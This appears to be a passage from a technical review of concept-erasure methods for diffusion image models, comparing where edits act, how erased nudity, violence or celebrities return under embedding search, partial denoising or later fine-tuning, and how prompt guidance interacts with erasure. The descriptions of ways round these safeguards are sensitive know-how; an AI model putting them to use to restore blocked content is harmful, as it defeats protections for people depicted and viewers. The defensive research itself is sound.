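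*LACUNA* (2026) describes a more basic problem. Researchers don't know where a model stores a piece of knowledge, so comparing one search method with another shows only whether the two agree. The paper's test model avoids this because its makers fixed the storage location before training. If an image model were trained the same way, with pictures of one kind allowed to change only certain blocks, researchers could check whether the searches described in earlier sections find the right location.

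### Whether the reasoning applies to image models

Much of this should also hold for diffusion models. Diffusion transformers also add each block's result to a running total, and the sampler runs the whole network many times, so an edit can take effect again at every step. The nudity results look similar to ROME's, in that edits at very different sites all work fairly well. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, RECE, ESD, ConceptPrune and CAD each removed most of the nudity, even though they change different weights.

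The main counterexample is the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, where the 2023 edit by Basu and colleagues worked only at the layer that causal tracing had picked out. This is the closest experiment to a repeat of the language-model test, but it's much weaker because they averaged each layer's scores over objects, styles and facts. Averages of this kind had also seemed to support tracing in language models until Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts. Tracing also chose the same layer for every kind of content, so the experiment can't show whether tracing a particular concept helps to edit that concept.

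Basu and colleagues argued in 2024 that an editor would have to change many layers of the U-Net to remove an object, because any one of them could restore it. Yet SAeUron later removed nearly all nudity by changing a single block's activations. Nudity may differ from objects, but it seems more likely that the layers did not store the object independently and that a strong enough edit to one overrides the others.

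None of the diffusion studies discussed so far tests, concept by concept, whether edits work better at sites where the concept is more strongly localized. A test would take little compute. A researcher could run LocoGen on 100 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, apply the same edit to each of the 16 cross-attention layers for every concept, and measure how much LocoGen's scores improve predictions of edit success beyond knowing which layer was edited.

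### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would apply the same edit to the located sites, to an equal number of random sites of the same type (drawn several times), and to all the sites. The researcher would adjust the edit's strength in each group until all of them did the same damage to harmless pictures, including those of swimmers and statues, and then compare how much nudity was left.

Matching the damage can change the answer, as these invented results show:

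| Invented results | Nudity removed at equal strength | Harmless pictures spoiled at equal strength | Nudity removed when 5% of harmless pictures are spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located sites | 70% | 5% | 70% |
| Random sites | 25% | 1% | 60% |
| All sites | 95% | 20% | 68% |

Editing the located sites removes almost three times as much nudity as editing random sites at the same strength. When the edits do equal damage, the advantage over random sites shrinks to ten points, and editing the located sites is barely better than editing everything.

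The language-model result suggests another control, which is to edit the same default site for every concept. Layer 6 was a good place to edit almost any fact, regardless of what tracing showed for that fact. If one U-Net block works equally well for nudity, blood and guns, a developer needs to find it only once.

Published studies use only parts of this design. Basu and colleagues found that editing LocoGen's layers worked better than updating every layer of the U-Net, but their main results don't include a comparison with random layers. They also describe their method as about as good as existing editing methods but applicable to more models. The comparison by Zarei and colleagues on PixArt-α also lacks random blocks, and neither the head-weighting test by Zhang and colleagues nor SHIFT's comparison of block groups was done at equal damage. The evaluations of CAD and ConceptPrune use baselines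 that differ in the edit as well as the site. For nudity, violence and weapons, the claim that location improves removal is still mostly untested.

### Avoiding a concept or losing the ability to draw it

Location might also matter if an edit in the right place removed the concept more permanently. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways an erasure method might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the method steers generation away from the concept when the prompt asks for it, but the model can still generate it. In destruction-based removal, the method makes images of the concept unlikely under any conditions.

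Both produce the same result on an ordinary prompt, a coherent picture of something else. So Lu and colleagues used four kinds of probe:

- searching for an input that still produces the concept;
- supplying visual context, such as a picture with a part missing or one that the original model has begun;
- adding noise during generation, so that the run can wander into pictures it would normally avoid;
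- following what the model draws in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger.

The study tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three art styles. The methods were UCE, RECE, two versions of ESD, STEREO, gradient ascent and a task-vector method. STEREO searches for prompts that defeat the erasure, then trains the model against them. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the concept. The task-vector method trains the model to produce more of the concept, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction from that training. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and, in the last column, how often it recognised other concepts the model was supposed to keep.

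| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched-for embedding | Picture begun by the original model (5 of 50 steps) | The same (10 of 50 steps) | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
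| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to work on ordinary prompts, but their results differ in the other columns. Lu and colleagues class UCE and both versions of ESD as methods that mostly steer generation away from the concept. Gradient ascent comes closest to removing it. RECE and STEREO are harder to classify because both block the concept better under adversarial prompts than when the edited model completes an image that the original model began.

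The methods that leave the fewest traces of a concept also do the most damage to other concepts. After gradient ascent, the classifier recognised other concepts in only 52% of pictures, compared with 75% after UCE. Some of the apparent removal may therefore be a general loss of drawing ability. Comparing the methods at equal damage would help here too, for instance by weakening gradient ascent until it does no more damage than ESD-u and then repeating the probes.

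Comparing the two versions of ESD comes close to such a test. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u fine-tunes the U-Net more broadly. They preserve other concepts almost equally well (71.3% and 70.4%), but the embedding found by search restores the removed concept half as often after ESD-u as after ESD-x. This is good evidence that the choice of layers can affect how well a removal lasts. However, neither set of layers was chosen by locating the concept, so the comparison doesn't show that locating it helps.

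A model edited with UCE produces almost no pictures of the removed concept when it runs all 50 steps. If the original model runs the first 5 steps before the edited model takes over, the concept appears in 43% of pictures. This rises to 62% if the original model runs the first 10 steps, compared with 78% if it runs all 50. The first steps evidently settle much of what the picture will show, and an edited model that takes over after them often still draws the concept.

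Some of the other probes are less informative. In one, the model fills in a missing part of a picture that still shows the rest of the object, and the classifier then judges the whole picture. Every method scored between 62% and 69%, against 78% for the unmodified model, so these scores are weak evidence about any of them. In the noise test, Lu and colleagues ran each model several times and kept the picture closest to the concept, so some of the increase would occur by chance.

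They tested no unsafe content and say that abstract ideas such as violence are beyond the study's scope. Results for nudity could differ because nudity is harder to separate from ordinary pictures of people than a church or a parachute is from other objects.

### Erased concepts that return after fine-tuning

In every probe so far, someone deliberately looks for the concept. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when someone simply continues to train the model, as developers routinely do to teach it a new subject or improve its pictures.

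They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 with seven methods, then fine-tuned each model on random pictures of the same general type, excluding the erased concepts. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of other celebrities. They call the return of an erased concept "concept resurgence". For unsafe content, they tested self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, generating pictures from I2P prompts and scoring them with Q16. For version 1.4, the table gives the share of pictures that showed the erased content before and after fine-tuning.

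| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |

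UCE's removal lasted in all three columns, but it had removed little unsafe content to begin with. Each prompt had at least a 70% chance of producing an inappropriate picture, and after UCE, Q16 still flagged 65% of the pictures. SalUn's increase was small for the same reason. Only MACE both removed much of the unsafe content and kept it out, since its rise of four points is within the variation between random seeds. MACE did much worse on celebrities. SDD has no score for unsafe content because it left the model unable to produce usable pictures.

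SHS and SalUn are the most relevant to the question of location because both first find the weights with the most influence on the concept, then fine-tune those. SHS lost most of its effect in every column, so choosing the influential weights did not make the removal last. The methods also differ in how they edit the model, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. UCE and MACE rewrite cross-attention with a formula (MACE adds some fine-tuning), while the others use gradient-based training throughout.

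Suriyakumar and colleagues varied only the location of ESD's edits, for one celebrity and one copyrighted character. They fine-tuned all the weights, only cross-attention, or everything except cross-attention. Cross-attention mattered most, and adding all the other weights protected only marginally better against resurgence. This seems to conflict with the advantage of ESD-u over ESD-x in Lu and colleagues' tests. But editing cross-attention may be enough for people named in the prompt, as it is for artists, and not for concepts that an embedding found by search can produce without the name. Unsafe content may be closer to those concepts.

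After fine-tuning, some models drew an erased object when the prompt asked for a different one, such as a car instead of an aeroplane. This happened in at least one test with each of UCE, MACE, ESD and SDD, but not with SalUn, SHS or EraseDiff.

To explain why unrelated pictures can undo an erasure, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a model that is a single matrix $W$, trained to predict the noise in noisy pictures. With $P_C$ as the projection onto the directions of the erased concept, erasure means $P_C W = 0$. They conclude that some resurgence is inevitable if the fine-tuning gradients overlap with those directions. In this simple model, the gradient there works out as

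$$P_C\,\nabla_W \mathcal L = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;P_C$$

where $\alpha_t$ sets the noise level, as before. The fine-tuning pictures have dropped out, so any pictures at all will start to change the weights in the erased directions. But a change in the weights isn't yet a return of the concept. If the new pictures contain nothing along those directions, training teaches $W$ to treat whatever it finds there as noise and remove it. The theory therefore explains why an erasure is fragile better than it explains why a particular face comes back.

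The layers that control a concept may be more stable than its erasure. Basu and colleagues (2024) examined OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Midjourney pictures, and found that the best layers to edit were the same as in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A developer who fine-tunes a model might therefore be able to repeat an edit at the same layers without searching again, though nobody had erased anything from OpenJourney beforehand.

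### Prompt-based guidance on a model that has already unlearned

If neither kind of safeguard is complete, a developer might both erase the concept from the weights and steer away from it during generation. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They erased the concept with DUO, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures. Its $\beta$ setting keeps the model close to the original, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger erasure. They guided generation with Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) or SAFREE, which moves the prompt's token embeddings away from a list of unsafe words.

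The figures are the share of prompts that gave a safe picture, for 95 adversarial nudity prompts and 150 violence prompts from I2P:

| $\beta$ | Nudity, DUO alone | With SLD | With SAFREE | Violence, DUO alone | With SLD | With SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 89.7% | 94.7% | 93.7% | 60.7% | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| 500 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 84.2% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| 1000 | 71.6% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 61.3% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
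| 2000 | 44.2% | 48.4% | 56.8% | 18.7% | 58.0% | 57.3% |

In several of the reported results, guidance made the model less safe. The largest drop in the share of safe images was from 92.6% to 84.2%, or eight of the 95 prompts. For violence, though, guidance tripled the safe share in the most weakly erased model, so the paper's title is too strong.

Some of that gain disappears after accounting for how much the pictures changed. Shin and colleagues measured the pictures' similarity to the original model's as 1 minus LPIPS. With SLD, the $\beta = 2000$ model gave 58% safe pictures at a similarity of 0.83. Without SLD, the $\beta = 1000$ model gave 61% at 0.82, so erasing a little more would have achieved about the same result as adding SLD. At $\beta = 1000$, SLD did help. It gave 76% safe pictures at a similarity of 0.78, while DUO alone needed $\beta = 500$ to reach 75%, at a similarity of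 only 0.63.

Shin and colleagues attribute the problem to SLD's reliance on text: its safety term depends on how the model responds to an unsafe text. If erasure has trained the model to ignore "nudity", that response no longer points toward nudity, and subtracting it doesn't help. The model may still generate a nude body from a prompt that avoids the word.

To test this, they replaced the unsafe words with an embedding learned from unsafe pictures. In the $\beta = 2000$ model with SLD, this raised the share of safe images for nudity from 48% to 94% and lowered the similarity from 0.78 to 0.71. An embedding learned on one version of the model also worked on the others. So DUO had left the concept in place and mainly cut its connection to the usual words. This may not be true of other erasure methods, since DUO was the only one they tested.

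The result also suggests that knowing where safeguards act could help in choosing which ones to combine. Prompt-based guidance and erasure can interfere with each other because both depend on how the model responds to text. A safeguard that reads or changes the image features, such as UVR's patch masking, might combine better with an erased model. The same 245 prompts would be enough for a first test.

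### Safeguards that leave the weights alone

SLD, SHIFT and SAeUron act only during generation, so they do not remove concepts by the standard of Lu and colleagues' probes. Anyone who has the weights can switch them off, just like an output filter. Lu and colleagues give this weakness as a reason researchers turned to editing the weights.

These methods can still be useful without removing knowledge. A company that hosts a model controls the sampler, and its users can't switch off the steering or fine-tune the weights unless the company lets them. They usually can't supply their own embedding or a partially denoised latent either, so they couldn't use several of the probes that defeat UCE and ESD. For such a service, the relevant tests are adversarial prompts and whatever else the service accepts. These include tests of visual context if users can upload pictures for editing, and of resurgence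 if the service sells fine-tuning.

Permanent removal matters more for a developer who publishes the weights, but only if the original version isn't public too. Nearly all the erasure experiments above use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or its close relatives, and someone who wants nudity from those models can use the unmodified version instead of attacking an erased copy. If a developer erases a concept before the first release, the erased copy is the only one outside the company. That developer would have the most reason to prefer methods that survive fine-tuning, even if they do some damage to other pictures.
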